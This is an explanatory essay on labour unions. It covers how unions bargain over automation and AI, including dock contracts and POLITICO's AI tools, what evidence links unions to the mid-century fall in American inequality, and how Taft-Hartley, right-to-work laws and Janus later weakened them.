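The contract bans fully automated terminals and fully automated cargo equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Ports may use remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, provided a union member controls the movement of cargo to and from ships and lorries. When a new crane of this kind serves ships and lorries at once, it needs at least one operator of its own.

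For other new technology, an employer must tell the union what the machine does, how many people it needs and what new work it creates. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, and a joint committee then has 30. If both fail, the dispute goes within another 30 days to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can delay most machines by six months or more and bargain over the jobs that come with them, but it can't veto them. An employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day to the local fund that distributes the container payments.

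Office work gets stricter protection. Employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to do clerical work. Clerks must also check every container at the gate by eye and in real time, even when its details are already in the computer.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* notes that semi-automated cranes will still need fewer people than conventional ones, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The magazine also says employers promised an extra job for each crane already in place, but the contract keeps existing cranes at their current staffing and applies the one-operator rule only to new ones.

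### Newsrooms and Europe

Journalists at POLITICO have tested an AI clause in arbitration. Their union contract, which covers about 260 of them, lets management introduce AI tools only after 60 days' notice and bargaining, and only with human oversight of the results. In 2024 management launched two tools without taking these steps. One wrote live summaries of political events, and the other let paying subscribers generate policy reports.

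The union filed its complaint in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. CWA, the journalists' parent union, calls it one of the country's first major arbitration rulings on AI and journalism. POLITICO later agreed to shut down both tools, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The ruling depended on POLITICO's own contract and doesn't bind other publishers. POLITICO could also try again if it gives notice and keeps an editor involved.

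European agreements tend to cover more people in less detail. In 2020 the main EU-wide employers' and union organisations signed a framework agreement on digital technology, which calls for humans to stay in control of AI and for employers to tell workers' representatives about it early. It leaves national organisations to put this into practice and sets no penalties. Spain's 2021 banking agreement is more concrete and gives employees across the industry a right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated systems, except where the law allows them. A bank can still use software to rank its staff if a person makes the decision, and the right doesn't stop it from closing branches.

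### What gave unions leverage?

The strongest unions controlled a bottleneck, a point where a few people could stop a much larger amount of business. Dockers are the clearest example, since ships have few other places to unload. In the earlier wage formula, the employer loses far more than the strikers' wages, so there is more to bargain over. Musicians had a weaker bottleneck because companies could sell old records, and the companies with the most old records held out longest. Studios also have libraries of old films and can produce abroad. Generative AI could give them another alternative, which may be why both guilds tried to agree rules for its use before it became good enough to replace strikers.

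Covering the whole industry mattered almost as much. If every record company pays 2 cents a record, none loses sales to a cheaper rival, and the customer pays most of the cost. Once competitors can avoid the payment, the union has to choose between the levy and its members' jobs. Non-union mines created this problem for the coal fund, and imported cars created a similar one for the UAW. In 1979 the UAW gave up raises Chrysler had already promised, because the government made this a condition of guaranteeing Chrysler's loans. SAG-AFTRA similarly says it doesn't seek a total ban on AI because it can't control companies it doesn't bargain with.

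Coal and West Coast dock unions both accepted machines in exchange for money, but how much workers suffered depended on demand. Cargo grew quickly enough in the 1960s to keep registered dockers at work, while coal was losing customers, so its agreement left mining towns with mass unemployment. Hollywood in 2026 looks more like coal. The WGA blamed a contraction in the industry for its health fund's shortage of money, and actors' minimum pay will rise by 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year after the 2023 strike.

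These cases are not a fair sample, because historians remember the unions that won something. Most workers who lost jobs to machines in these years had no union, or one too weak to get a fund or a guarantee.

### Insiders, unneeded jobs and delay

Critics of unions argue that such bargains protect current members at everyone else's expense, and there is considerable evidence for this. "B" men on the West Coast docks had no share of the fund, unemployed miners lost their medical cards, and customers paid for many of the gains through higher prices.

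Some unions kept jobs that no longer had a purpose. American railways had to employ firemen, who tended the boilers on steam engines, on diesel locomotives that had no boiler. The union said they were needed as lookouts. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators let railways phase out about 90% of these jobs on freight and yard engines. In many newspaper plants, printers insisted on setting type for advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then melted the type down. New York's printers gave up their control over new technology in 1974 in return for guaranteed jobs for life. By then four of the city's seven main newspapers had closed. A 114-day strike in 1962–63 had weakened them, though television and the move to the suburbs hurt them too.

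There is also evidence that unions can reduce innovation. The economists Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared American companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar in other ways. Three years later, the companies where the union had won were producing 8.7% fewer patents. This fits the worry that unions discourage investment, but patents measure new inventions, and a company can buy machines without inventing any. On the West Coast docks, the union's agreement sped up the use of machines.

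It is harder to tell whether the present dock contract delays useful technology. Port operators argue that American ports have fallen behind automated ones such as Rotterdam. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that was limited to 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume after installing modern yard cranes of the kind the contract still permits. The case against the ban on full automation is weaker, since the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automated ports can still be cheaper to run where wages are high, and American dockers' wages are very high. The rule that a clerk must look at every container whose details are already in the computer is harder to defend, except as a way to protect the clerk's job.

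## Did unions cause the mid-century fall in inequality?

American incomes became much more equal in the 1940s and stayed that way until about 1970, a change economists call the Great Compression. Collins and Niemesh (2018) report in *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States* that men near the bottom of the pay scale gained far more in the 1940s than men near the top, and that the narrowing was about as large as the widening of the 1970s and 1980s combined. Over the twentieth century, union density and inequality moved in nearly opposite directions. But the 1940s also brought a world war, government control of wages, and changes in schooling and taxes, so this correlation alone can't show that unions caused the fall in inequality.

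### What the old data lacked

To measure how unions affected inequality, researchers need to know the income and union status of the same people. The US census has never included a question about union membership. The government's monthly household survey added one only in 1973, when unions in private industry were already in decline. For the years when unions were growing, economists had little more than the unions' own membership totals, which the AFL and the CIO exaggerated to outdo each other. In 1942 a private CIO investigation concluded that the CIO's official membership figure was double the true one.

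Farber and colleagues found the missing information in opinion polls, where pollsters had often asked since 1937 whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, mostly by Gallup, with about 980,000 responses, and used government surveys for later years. Many of the polls had no question about income, so the income results come from a smaller set. The polls also recorded union membership by household, so someone married to a union member counts as part of a union household.

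### Who joined and what they gained

Whether unions narrow pay gaps depends on whom they organise. If they mostly help craftsmen who would be well paid anyway, they can make incomes less equal. Employers may also hire fewer people at the union wage, leaving the rest to compete for non-union jobs. Milton Friedman and other prominent economists made similar arguments in the early post-war decades.

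The polls suggest that unions around 1960 drew more heavily on less-educated workers than they did before or later. Each extra year of schooling then made a person about 5 percentage points less likely to live in a union household, compared with 2 to 3 points before and early in the Second World War and about zero by 2000. White people in the 1960s were about 10 points less likely to live in a union household than others in the same state. Because that comparison is within states, it leaves out the large disadvantage Black workers faced because many of them lived in the South, where unions were weak.

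The union premium is the extra income of union members or households over similar non-union ones. Farber and colleagues put it at 10% to 20% of household income, after allowing for age, education, race, state and, where they could, the number of people at work. They made more than 60 estimates for different years and surveys, and only a handful fall outside that range. The premium was roughly 4 percentage points larger for each year less of schooling, and from the 1940s to the 1990s it was also larger for non-white households. Incomes also varied less among union households than among similar non-union households. All of this would make incomes more equal.

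But a union household may earn more for reasons unrelated to the union. An employer who pays union wages attracts many applicants and may pick the most capable, while capable people who expect to do well on their own may avoid union jobs. The economist David Card argued that these two biases roughly cancel out, though *Sensitivity Analysis in Unconditional Quantile Effects* (2023) describes the disagreement as still substantial. One survey interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and their incomes showed almost the same premium when they entered or left a union household. This is a useful check, but the sample is small.

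Studies of workplaces where a union narrowly won or lost an election have found little evidence of higher wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote probably means workers expected little from the union, so these studies understate what unions usually achieve. That is plausible, and most unionised workplaces were organised long before the elections in these studies. Still, the average effect of a union on pay is less certain than the steady 10% to 20% premium might suggest.

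It is odd that the premium stayed steady while unions grew and then shrank enormously. Farber and his co-authors guess that workers may stop paying dues once the premium drops below some minimum, such as 5%, and that competition limits how much more employers can afford to pay. They say they have no clear solution.

### Three estimates of the effect on inequality

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Farber and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much of the coefficient's fall and later rise came from changes in unions.

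| Method | Share of the fall, 1936–68 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting households | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing years | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

Reweighting means comparing actual incomes with those in an imaginary country without unions. The researchers take only the non-union households and count some of them more heavily, so that together they match the whole population in education, race, age and state. If people without a high-school diploma made up 40% of the population but 30% of non-union households, each non-union household in that group would count one and a third times.

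By this measure, unions lowered the Gini by 0.011 in 1936 and by 0.023 in 1968. The growth in their effect equals about 24% of the 0.053 fall in the Gini over that period. By 2014 unions were lowering it by only 0.008, and this 0.015 drop in their effect equals about 10% of the 0.144 rise in the Gini since 1968. The article's introduction credits unions with "over one-fourth" of the earlier fall, but its table gives 23.8%.

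The calculation assumes that without unions, union households would have earned the same as similar non-union ones. It ignores industry and occupation, and it assumes that unions have no effect on anyone else's pay. The 1936 survey is also a weak starting point, because it covered mainly white, American-born married couples in selected places, and 1936 was a year of mass unemployment. Some of the later fall in inequality must reflect people going back to work.

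The estimate also depends heavily on how inequality is measured. Unions account for 46% of the fall in the ratio between a high income (higher than 90% of households) and a low one (higher than only 10%), but just 18% of the fall in the ratio between a high income and the middle one. Most of their effect was therefore in the lower half. In their appendix, Farber and colleagues also examine the later rise in inequality, between 1979 and 2014. They attribute 16% of the increase in the Gini for men's own earnings to the change in unions, compared with 11% of the increase for household income, which also depends on who lives together and how many of them work.

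The researchers compared years to see whether inequality was lower when union density was higher, allowing for the supply of educated workers and a smooth long-run trend. Between 1940 and 2004, a union density 10 percentage points higher was associated with a Gini coefficient about 0.016 lower. The estimate barely changed when they also allowed for unemployment, the minimum wage and the top rate of income tax.

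The comparison includes effects on non-members, such as those of laws that unions lobbied for. But it also includes the effects of many other things that rose and fell with unions, so Farber and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on unions' effect.

Comparing states removes many of these rival causes. Every state had access to the same technology and the same federal tax rates, so national changes can't explain why inequality fell more in some states than in others. But the method also removes any effect that unions had on the whole country, for example through Congress, which may be one reason its estimates for the earlier period are the lowest. It would overstate unions' effect on inequality if a new local industry both strengthened unions and evened out incomes, and understate it if workers organised because inequality was rising. The researchers found no sign that higher union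 density reduced a state's income per head, contrary to what many critics of unions would expect.

### How unions can raise non-union pay

An employer without a union may raise wages to keep one out. Starbucks, for example, recently offered raises at all company-run cafés except those that had unionised or might soon do so (Green, Sand and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Unions on Non-Union Wage Setting*).

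Unions can also improve a non-union worker's outside option, the r in the earlier wage formula, even where nobody is trying to organise. Suppose non-union jobs pay $20 an hour and union jobs $24, and a quarter of the jobs a worker could move to are union jobs. Those jobs pay $21 on average. If the share of union jobs falls to one in twenty, the average drops to $20.20. A non-union worker with bargaining power of 0.5 then loses half of the 80-cent difference, or 40 cents an hour.

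Green and colleagues estimate both effects by comparing the same industries in different American cities. Between 1980 and 2010, the average real wage of people starting a job fell by 16%, after allowing for changes in education, experience, race and gender. They attribute about a third of the fall to the decline of unions, and about half of that to lower pay in non-union jobs. Almost all of this loss of non-union pay came through the outside option, because by 1980 few employers faced much risk of a union election. The risk was far greater in the 1940s, so employers probably did more to keep unions out then.

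These estimates are larger than most earlier ones, which tended to be small and to depend heavily on what else researchers controlled for. The model also leaves out one way weaker unions could raise wages. If labour becomes cheaper, firms may try to hire more people and have to compete harder for them. Any new source of well-paid jobs would also improve workers' outside options, as unions do.

Spillovers could partly explain why the estimated effect of unions is larger in the comparison of years than in the reweighting. When Farber and colleagues added an estimate of spillovers to the reweighting, the share of the 1936–68 fall that they attributed to growing membership rose from 28% to 36%. (These figures leave out changes in the union premium, so they differ from the 24% in the table.) Politics may also explain part of the difference. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022)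 notes that the effects found in studies of individual workplaces are too small to match those for the whole economy, and suggests that unions might also have an effect through laws that redistribute income.

### The Wagner Act and the war as an experiment

In all three comparisons, something else might have caused both the growth of unions and the fall in inequality. Farber and colleagues therefore looked for union growth that came from federal policy instead of local conditions. Economists call such an outside source of change an instrument.

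They used two measures. The first is how many members per head unions gained in each state through labour-board elections and large strikes for recognition between 1935 and 1938, just after the Wagner Act passed. The second is the value of defence contracts per head from 1940 to 1945, because wartime rules helped unions grow in defence plants. Washington set both policies, but they mattered more in states that already had the industries they affected. Strikes had also been more common in those states since at least 1914, though employers usually won them until the law changed.

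The researchers compared 1929 with 1938 and 1938 with 1947, which avoids the years of wartime wage controls. Using both instruments together, they estimate that a 10-point rise in union density reduces the top tenth's share of a state's income by 6.2 percentage points and raises the labour share by 3.3 points. Without Michigan, the home of the car industry and the most affected state, the estimates are 5.6 and 2.3 points. There is no matching estimate for the Gini because state figures for it are not available before 1940.

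Between 1936 and 1968, the share of households with a union member rose by about 12 points, and the top tenth's share of national income fell by about 12. If each 10-point rise in union households lowered the top tenth's share by 6.2 points, unions would account for about 60% of that fall. Farber and colleagues suggest that the effect was unusually strong because unions had just organised the country's largest companies, including General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel, and they warn against applying the estimate to other periods. The estimate could also be too high because the affected states differed in some other way.

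The most obvious difference is war production. Defence plants needed huge numbers of workers with little schooling, and that demand could have narrowed pay gaps without unions. This matters because the stronger evidence comes from the war, and the Wagner Act instrument alone can't rule out that unions had no effect.

The Korean War offers a way to check. From 1950 to 1953 defence contracts went largely to the same states as in the Second World War, and the government again controlled wages and prices. But this time it didn't require contractors to accept unions. Union density didn't grow more in states with more contracts, and inequality didn't fall more. Farber and colleagues also found that the Second World War raised manufacturing employment in the affected states only until 1946, while the change in inequality lasted.

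This is good evidence against the idea that any burst of defence spending makes incomes more equal. It isn't conclusive, because the Korean War was a smaller mobilisation and began when there was much less inequality to reduce.

### Evidence from local labour markets

Collins and Niemesh studied the same period with different data. They divided the country into 467 local areas and compared changes in men's weekly pay. Nobody had recorded union membership for such small areas, so they estimated how exposed each one was to union growth. An area with many metalworkers in 1940 counts as more exposed than one with many shop assistants, because unions grew quickly in metal manufacturing nationally.

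The ratio of high to low pay, again comparing the 90% and 10% points, fell by about 22% in the typical area during the 1940s. It fell further in more exposed areas, even when comparing areas with similar schooling, war contracts and demand for skilled workers. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, the ratio fell further by an amount equal to 32% of the average fall. Most of this extra narrowing was in the lower half of the distribution, as in the reweighting by Farber and colleagues. The pattern was still faintly visible in 2000.

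The 32% is a difference between places, not the unions' share of the national fall. Multiplying the estimate by the average area's exposure would attribute more than four-fifths of that fall to unions, leaving implausibly little for anything else. Collins and Niemesh don't try to separate unions from the wartime labour board, which set wages as well as protecting unions, so their estimate includes some of the board's effect. Leaving out farm labourers also reduces the estimates by a quarter to a half. But two sources of data point to the same places and the same part of the pay scale, which makes the link harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

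### Schooling, war, taxes and wage controls

Goldin and the economist Lawrence Katz describe wages as the result of a race between education and technology. New technology increases the demand for educated workers, while schools increase the supply. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from less than a tenth in 1910 to about half by 1940, so employers no longer had to pay as much extra for educated staff. Farber and colleagues, comparing different years, find that people who had been to college had a smaller pay advantage when the supply of graduates was larger, as Goldin and Katz would predict.

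Schooling does less to explain why pay also narrowed among people with the same education and experience. It also changes slowly, while much of the narrowing happened within a few years. As Farber and colleagues point out, Goldin and Katz themselves think supply and demand can't explain all of the narrowing in the 1940s, and they give unions some of the credit.

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage put more weight on mass warfare. They argue that when governments conscripted millions of ordinary men, voters thought it fair for the rich to pay more tax in return. In a 2009 study of thirteen countries, they also found little evidence that centralised wage bargaining explained the long fall in top incomes. This seriously weakens the case that unions were the main reason for the fall at the top, since top incomes fell in countries with very different unions. The finding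 is less relevant to low and middle incomes, where the American evidence for the influence of unions is stronger.

Polls from 1945 don't support the related idea that the war left Americans with a stronger belief in equality. In one, 62% said workers had done best financially out of the war, and only 9% thought workers should be earning more. In another, 56% said they had a less favourable view of unions than before the war. The polls are weaker evidence against Scheve and Stasavage's argument, because someone can think less of unions and still want the rich to pay for a war.

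These studies measure top incomes before tax, so high tax rates could reduce them only indirectly, for instance by discouraging executives from seeking larger salaries. Executive pay fell relative to other pay during the war, but economists disagree about the cause. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) notes that Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez emphasise the wartime board's control of salaries. Carola Frydman and Raven Molloy think unions were the main restraint.

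Wage controls are the most direct rival explanation. Vickers and Ziebarth explain in *The Effects of the National War Labor Board on Labor Income Inequality* (2021) that the board set a pay level, or "bracket", for each type of job in each region. It limited raises for workers below the bracket and froze wages above it. In *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II* (2024), they calculate that the brackets could have cut the ratio of high to low pay by about 29% between 1939 and 1945. That is more than the ratio fell in the typical local area over the whole decade, so in principle the controls could explain the entire fall. But the figure is hypothetical, and the brackets would have narrowed differences between states much more than differences between occupations.

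The wage controls ended soon after the war, but inequality stayed low for another 25 years. Prices rose quickly in 1946 and 1947 and millions of people changed jobs, which should have made it easy for old pay gaps to return. Ziebarth and Vickers (2022) nevertheless find that the controls had some lasting effect. The government also controlled wages in war industries during the First World War, but no strong unions remained afterwards, and inequality rose sharply in the 1920s. Unions may therefore have mattered most by preserving the narrower pay gaps that the wartime board had helped to create.

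Most of these explanations can be true together. More schooling reduced the advantage of educated workers, while unions and the wartime board raised low pay and made wages for similar work more uniform. Taxes and salary controls held down top incomes. Estimates suggest that unions account for between a seventh and a third of the fall in the Gini from 1936 to 1968, which leaves at least two-thirds to other causes. Nobody has convincingly divided the rest among those causes. The shares can't simply be added together either, because unions campaigned for higher taxes and minimum wages, and the board controlled pay while it helped unions grow.

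## How did opponents reverse the gains in law?

About 4.6 million American workers went on strike in 1946, more than in any other year. Prices were rising, wartime overtime had ended, and unions no longer felt bound by their promise not to strike. Car workers, steelworkers, meat packers and electrical workers walked out that winter. In the spring a coal strike forced cities to dim their lights, and a two-day railway strike stopped almost every train. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, asked Congress for power to draft railway strikers into the army.

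### The Taft-Hartley Act

The National Association of Manufacturers had wanted to repeal the Wagner Act since 1935. In December 1946 it called for amendments instead and advertised widely to win support for them. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress for the first time since Hoover's presidency, and employers' lawyers helped write the House bill. Truman vetoed the final version, the Taft-Hartley Act, in June 1947. Congress overrode him by 331 to 83 in the House and 68 to 25 in the Senate. More House Democrats voted for the Act than against it, and most of those who voted for it were southerners.

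The Taft-Hartley Act banned the closed shop, in which an employer hires only people who already belong to the union. A contract could still require new workers to join within 30 days, but section 14(b) let states forbid that too.

It also limited the help that one group of workers could give another. A union in dispute with a furniture factory could no longer call a strike at a shop to make the shop stop selling the factory's furniture. This tactic, the secondary boycott, had let workers with a lot of leverage, such as truck drivers, use it to help workers with little.

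Supervisors lost the Wagner Act's protection altogether. The Supreme Court had confirmed foremen's right to unionise only three months earlier, and a foremen's union had recruited tens of thousands of members, mainly in the car industry. The union soon collapsed. Employers could now dismiss a foreman for joining a union and rely on foremen to keep some production going in a strike.

Other parts of the Act addressed complaints employers had made since 1935. It listed unfair practices by unions, including coercing workers and refusing to bargain. It gave employers more freedom to argue against a union, let workers vote to remove one, and put an independent general counsel in charge of the labour board's prosecutions. It also let the president ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangered national health or safety.

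There was a reasonable case for much of this. A closed shop let a union decide who could work in a trade, and some unions used that power to keep out Black workers. Secondary boycotts hurt businesses that had no part in the dispute. Unions exaggerated when they called the Act a "slave-labor" law, since they could still organise, bargain and strike over their own pay.

The manufacturers got much of what they asked for, but it is hard to show that their campaign was decisive. In 1946 a Congress with Democratic majorities had already passed a bill with some of the same restrictions. Truman vetoed that bill too, and the House fell five votes short of overriding him. The strikes and the election that followed could easily account for the extra votes.

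Union density stayed near a third until the mid-1950s, so the Taft-Hartley Act did not shrink unions at once. It may have done more to stop them from spreading. The CIO was trying to organise the South when the Act passed, and the campaign failed, but it had already stalled by the end of 1946 in the face of hostile employers, local police and racial division. White cites several scholars who think Taft-Hartley undid the New Deal's labour law, though he blames the original bargain.

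### Right-to-work laws

A right-to-work law bars contracts that require workers to pay the union that bargains for them. Florida and Arkansas adopted the first in 1944, and about a dozen states, mostly in the South and on the Great Plains, had them by the end of 1947. Farm and business groups supported these early campaigns. So did the Christian American Association of Texas, whose segregationist organiser, Vance Muse, warned that unions would force white and Black workers together.

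The laws weaken unions because a union has to represent everyone in its bargaining unit, including workers who pay nothing. Suppose a contract is worth $2,000 a year to each of 1,000 workers, and dues are $600 a year. A worker who stops paying saves $600 and keeps the $2,000, because one missing payment hardly affects the union. If 300 workers do this, the union loses $180,000 a year but still has to represent all 1,000.

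Supporters answer that nobody should have to pay for a representative they didn't choose. Some workers oppose their union's politics, and others would earn more without its contract, as some skilled workers at General Motors believed. Supporters also point out that unions themselves sought the right to represent everyone. Unions reply that a group that speaks for only some workers has much less bargaining power, and that employers have no duty to bargain with it. In the private sector, court rulings later weakened the objection about politics. Since 1988, workers there who refuse to join have been able to pay only for their representation.

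Voters often rejected right-to-work laws. In 1958 six states voted on them, and only Kansas passed one. In 1965 the House voted to repeal section 14(b), but a minority of senators prevented a vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic called a filibuster.

Corruption gave Congress another reason to act. Senate hearings from 1957 exposed theft and links to organised crime, above all in the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. A 1959 law required unions to hold secret ballots for their officers and publish their accounts. It also closed gaps in the ban on secondary boycotts, a change that had little to do with corruption. The corruption was real and has not gone away. In 2021 judges sent two former presidents of the United Auto Workers to prison for helping to embezzle members' money.

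### The labour law bill of 1978

By the 1970s many employers treated the Wagner Act's penalties as a cost of doing business. A bill backed by President Jimmy Carter would have set deadlines for union elections, doubled the back pay owed to workers illegally fired for union activity, and barred serious offenders from federal contracts. The House passed it by 257 to 163 in October 1977.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives founded in 1972, was divided over the bill. Many of its companies already dealt with unions, and some wanted to stay neutral, but its policy committee voted 19 to 11 to oppose the bill. The Roundtable joined the manufacturers, the US Chamber of Commerce and small-business groups in a campaign aimed at a few undecided senators. Small firms warned that faster elections would leave them no time to find a lawyer or put their case to workers.

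Senators Orrin Hatch and Richard Lugar led a filibuster that lasted nearly five weeks. The bill's supporters tried six times to end it but never got more than 58 of the 60 votes they needed. Douglas Fraser, president of the United Auto Workers, then accused business leaders of waging a "one-sided class war".

The argument that lobbying decided the result is strongest here. The president and a majority in both houses supported the bill, so a campaign had to influence only two senators to defeat it. Nobody can be sure that it did, since several of the undecided senators came from right-to-work states where the bill was unpopular anyway.

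Cowie notes that serious efforts to reform labour law failed under every Democratic administration from Truman's to Obama's. The House passed bills to make organising easier in 2007, 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed none of them. The filibuster makes existing law harder to change, so it has also helped to prevent a national right-to-work law.

### The air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. As federal employees they could not legally strike, and each had signed a promise not to. Their union had endorsed Ronald Reagan for president the year before. Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed 11,345 of them and barred them from being rehired. Supervisors, military controllers and non-strikers kept most flights running.

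The decision was Reagan's and the strike was illegal, so no business campaign was needed. A Supreme Court ruling in 1938 had already allowed private employers to replace strikers permanently. Most had been reluctant to do so, but in the years after Reagan's decision several large companies did, including the copper producer Phelps Dodge in 1983. Many historians think his example made the practice respectable.

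The number of strikes involving at least 1,000 workers fell from 381 in 1970 to 187 in 1980 and 54 in 1985. Unemployment, which reached almost 11% in 1982, also made striking riskier, so the dismissals probably sped up a decline that had other causes. The number never recovered. White counts perhaps 33 such strikes in 2023, which newspapers called the "Year of the Strike". Senate filibusters blocked bills to ban permanent replacements for strikers in 1992 and 1994.

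Reagan also changed labour law through appointments. His labour board reversed many earlier decisions (Haraden, 2025, *Declining Administrative Capacity in Worker Law*), and none of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

### Lower taxes at the top

Over the same decades Congress cut the taxes that had fallen most heavily on high incomes and company profits.

| Year | Top rate of income tax | Top rate of corporate income tax |
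|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 91% | 52% |
| 1965 | 70% | 48% |
| 1982 | 50% | 46% |
| 1988 | 28% | 34% |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 35% |
| 2018 | 37% | 21% |

The politics differed each time. The 1964 tax cut was a Democratic measure to increase spending and employment, and it had the support of business leaders and the AFL-CIO, the federation formed by the AFL and CIO in 1955. Lobbying mattered more in 1978. Carter had proposed taxing capital gains more heavily, but electronics firms and investors campaigned for the opposite, and Congress cut the top rate on capital gains to 28%. Lobbyists were less successful in 1986. Congress cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28%, but paid for this partly by raising the tax on capital gains, which had fallen to 20%, and by closing tax shelters that many industries fought to keep.

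The headline figures exaggerate the change, since few people had paid the old top rates on much of their income, but it was still large. Piketty and Saez estimate that the richest 0.01% of Americans paid about 71% of their income in federal taxes in 1960 and about 35% in 2004. Much of the difference comes from corporate and estate taxes, and the estimate assumes that owners of capital bear all the corporate tax.

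Supporters expected lower tax rates to encourage work and investment. The economists Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea found some evidence for this in postwar American data. In their estimates, even a tax cut limited to the top 1% raises incomes outside that group, though it also widens pre-tax inequality. David Hope and Julian Limberg found less support when they compared large tax cuts for the rich in 18 wealthy countries over fifty years. The top 1%'s share of national income rose by a little under one percentage point, and the cuts had no clear effect on growth or unemployment.

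### State campaigns from 2011 to 2017

Republicans won control of many state governments in November 2010. In March 2011 Wisconsin passed Act 10, which stopped most public employees from bargaining over anything except basic pay and limited negotiated raises to inflation. It also stopped employers from deducting union dues from these workers' pay. To remain the workers' bargaining representative, each union had to win a vote every year with the support of a majority of everyone in the bargaining unit, not just of those who voted. Police and firefighters were exempt.

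Governor Scott Walker said the law would help to close a budget deficit, and it saved money by making employees pay more towards their pensions and health insurance. It also gave school districts more freedom over pay, and the economist Barbara Biasi found that districts that used this freedom attracted better teachers and raised pupils' test scores. But Jason Baron, another economist, found that scores fell across the state in the first years after the law. Union density in Wisconsin dropped from 14.2% in 2010 to 8.1% in 2016.

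Indiana and Michigan passed right-to-work laws in 2012, Wisconsin in 2015, West Virginia in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017. Michigan, which had been the centre of the sit-down strikes, passed its law within days, in the last weeks of the legislative session. Much of the law's wording closely followed a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which state legislators and companies draft laws together. Wealthy donors and Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, also pressed for the law.

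Copied wording proves where a law's text came from, but not why legislators voted for it. Hertel-Fernandez compared large numbers of state bills with ALEC's model bills and found that legislators with little staff or experience were more likely to copy from the models. That suggests ALEC's help mattered most where legislators had few other sources of advice. Still, almost all of these laws needed Republican control of the state government, and many Republicans already wanted them.

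Voters did not consistently side with unions or their opponents. In 2011, 62% of Ohio voters rejected a law limiting public employees' bargaining, and in 2018, 67% of Missouri voters rejected a right-to-work law. But in 2012, Wisconsin voters kept Walker in office in a recall election, and Michigan voters decided against adding bargaining rights to the state constitution.

States have since reversed some of these laws. Democrats won full control of Michigan's government in 2022 and repealed its right-to-work law the next year, the first such repeal since Indiana's in 1965. The repeal took effect in February 2024 and left 26 states with right-to-work laws. Utah banned collective bargaining for public employees in 2025, but its legislature repealed the ban that December, after unions gathered enough signatures to force a statewide vote.

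### What right-to-work laws did

States with right-to-work laws had weaker unions and lower wages even before the laws passed, so comparing them with other states reveals very little about the laws' effects. The economists Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd looked instead at what changed in the five states that adopted the laws after 2011. Five years after adoption, union density was about 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and wages were about 1% lower.

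That is more than the loss of union jobs alone would explain. If unions raise only their own members' pay, and by about 17%, then losing 4 points of union density lowers the average wage by about 0.7%. Fortin and her colleagues also compared industries where unions were strong with those where they were weak. If the laws had affected wages only through density, unions would have to raise their members' pay by about 42%, far above most estimates. They conclude that non-union employers probably also paid less once they had less reason to fear a union. Other policies could account for part of the gap, since Wisconsin had limited public employees' bargaining shortly before.

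James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson studied elections from 1980 to 2016 by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. After a state passed a right-to-work law, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by about 3.5 points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Unions had less money for campaigns, and fewer likely Democratic voters reported being contacted about voting. State policy also moved to the right.

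Border counties usually share an economy and local news, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence than comparing whole states. The comparison can't rule out that Republicans passed the laws where their support was already about to grow. But if the estimates are even roughly right, each law made its own repeal less likely by weakening the party that would repeal it. Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points in 2016, so a tenth of the estimated effect could have changed the result there.

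Supporters of right-to-work laws mainly promise jobs. In 1998 the economist Thomas Holmes compared areas on either side of state borders and found that manufacturing's share of employment was about a third higher on the right-to-work side. He warned that he could not credit the laws alone, because these states also had other pro-business policies. More recently, Benjamin Austin and Matthew Lilley also compared border areas. They estimated that the laws raised manufacturing's share of employment by about 3 percentage points, and they found no loss of wages. But a study of Oklahoma, which adopted its law in 2001, found a fall in private-sector union membership and no clear effect on employment or wages.

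The evidence that manufacturers favour right-to-work states is therefore fairly good, at least over several decades. It is less useful for judging the effect on the country as a whole, because a factory built in Tennessee instead of Ohio adds no jobs nationally.

### Janus and public employees

In June 2018 the Supreme Court in effect imposed a right-to-work rule on all government employment. Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, objected to paying about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. A 1977 decision had allowed such fees if they paid for bargaining and not for politics. In *Janus v. AFSCME* the court overruled that decision by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that bargaining with a government is itself political, because it concerns public spending, so compulsory fees force people to support political speech. The dissenting justices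 answered that the old rule had worked for forty years and that many contracts relied on it.

Lawyers from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation and a conservative group in Illinois represented Janus, as part of a long campaign of similar cases. In 2016, after Justice Antonin Scalia died, the court had split four to four on the same question. Senate Republicans refused to consider President Obama's nominee to replace him, and Trump's first appointee, Neil Gorsuch, cast the deciding fifth vote for Janus.

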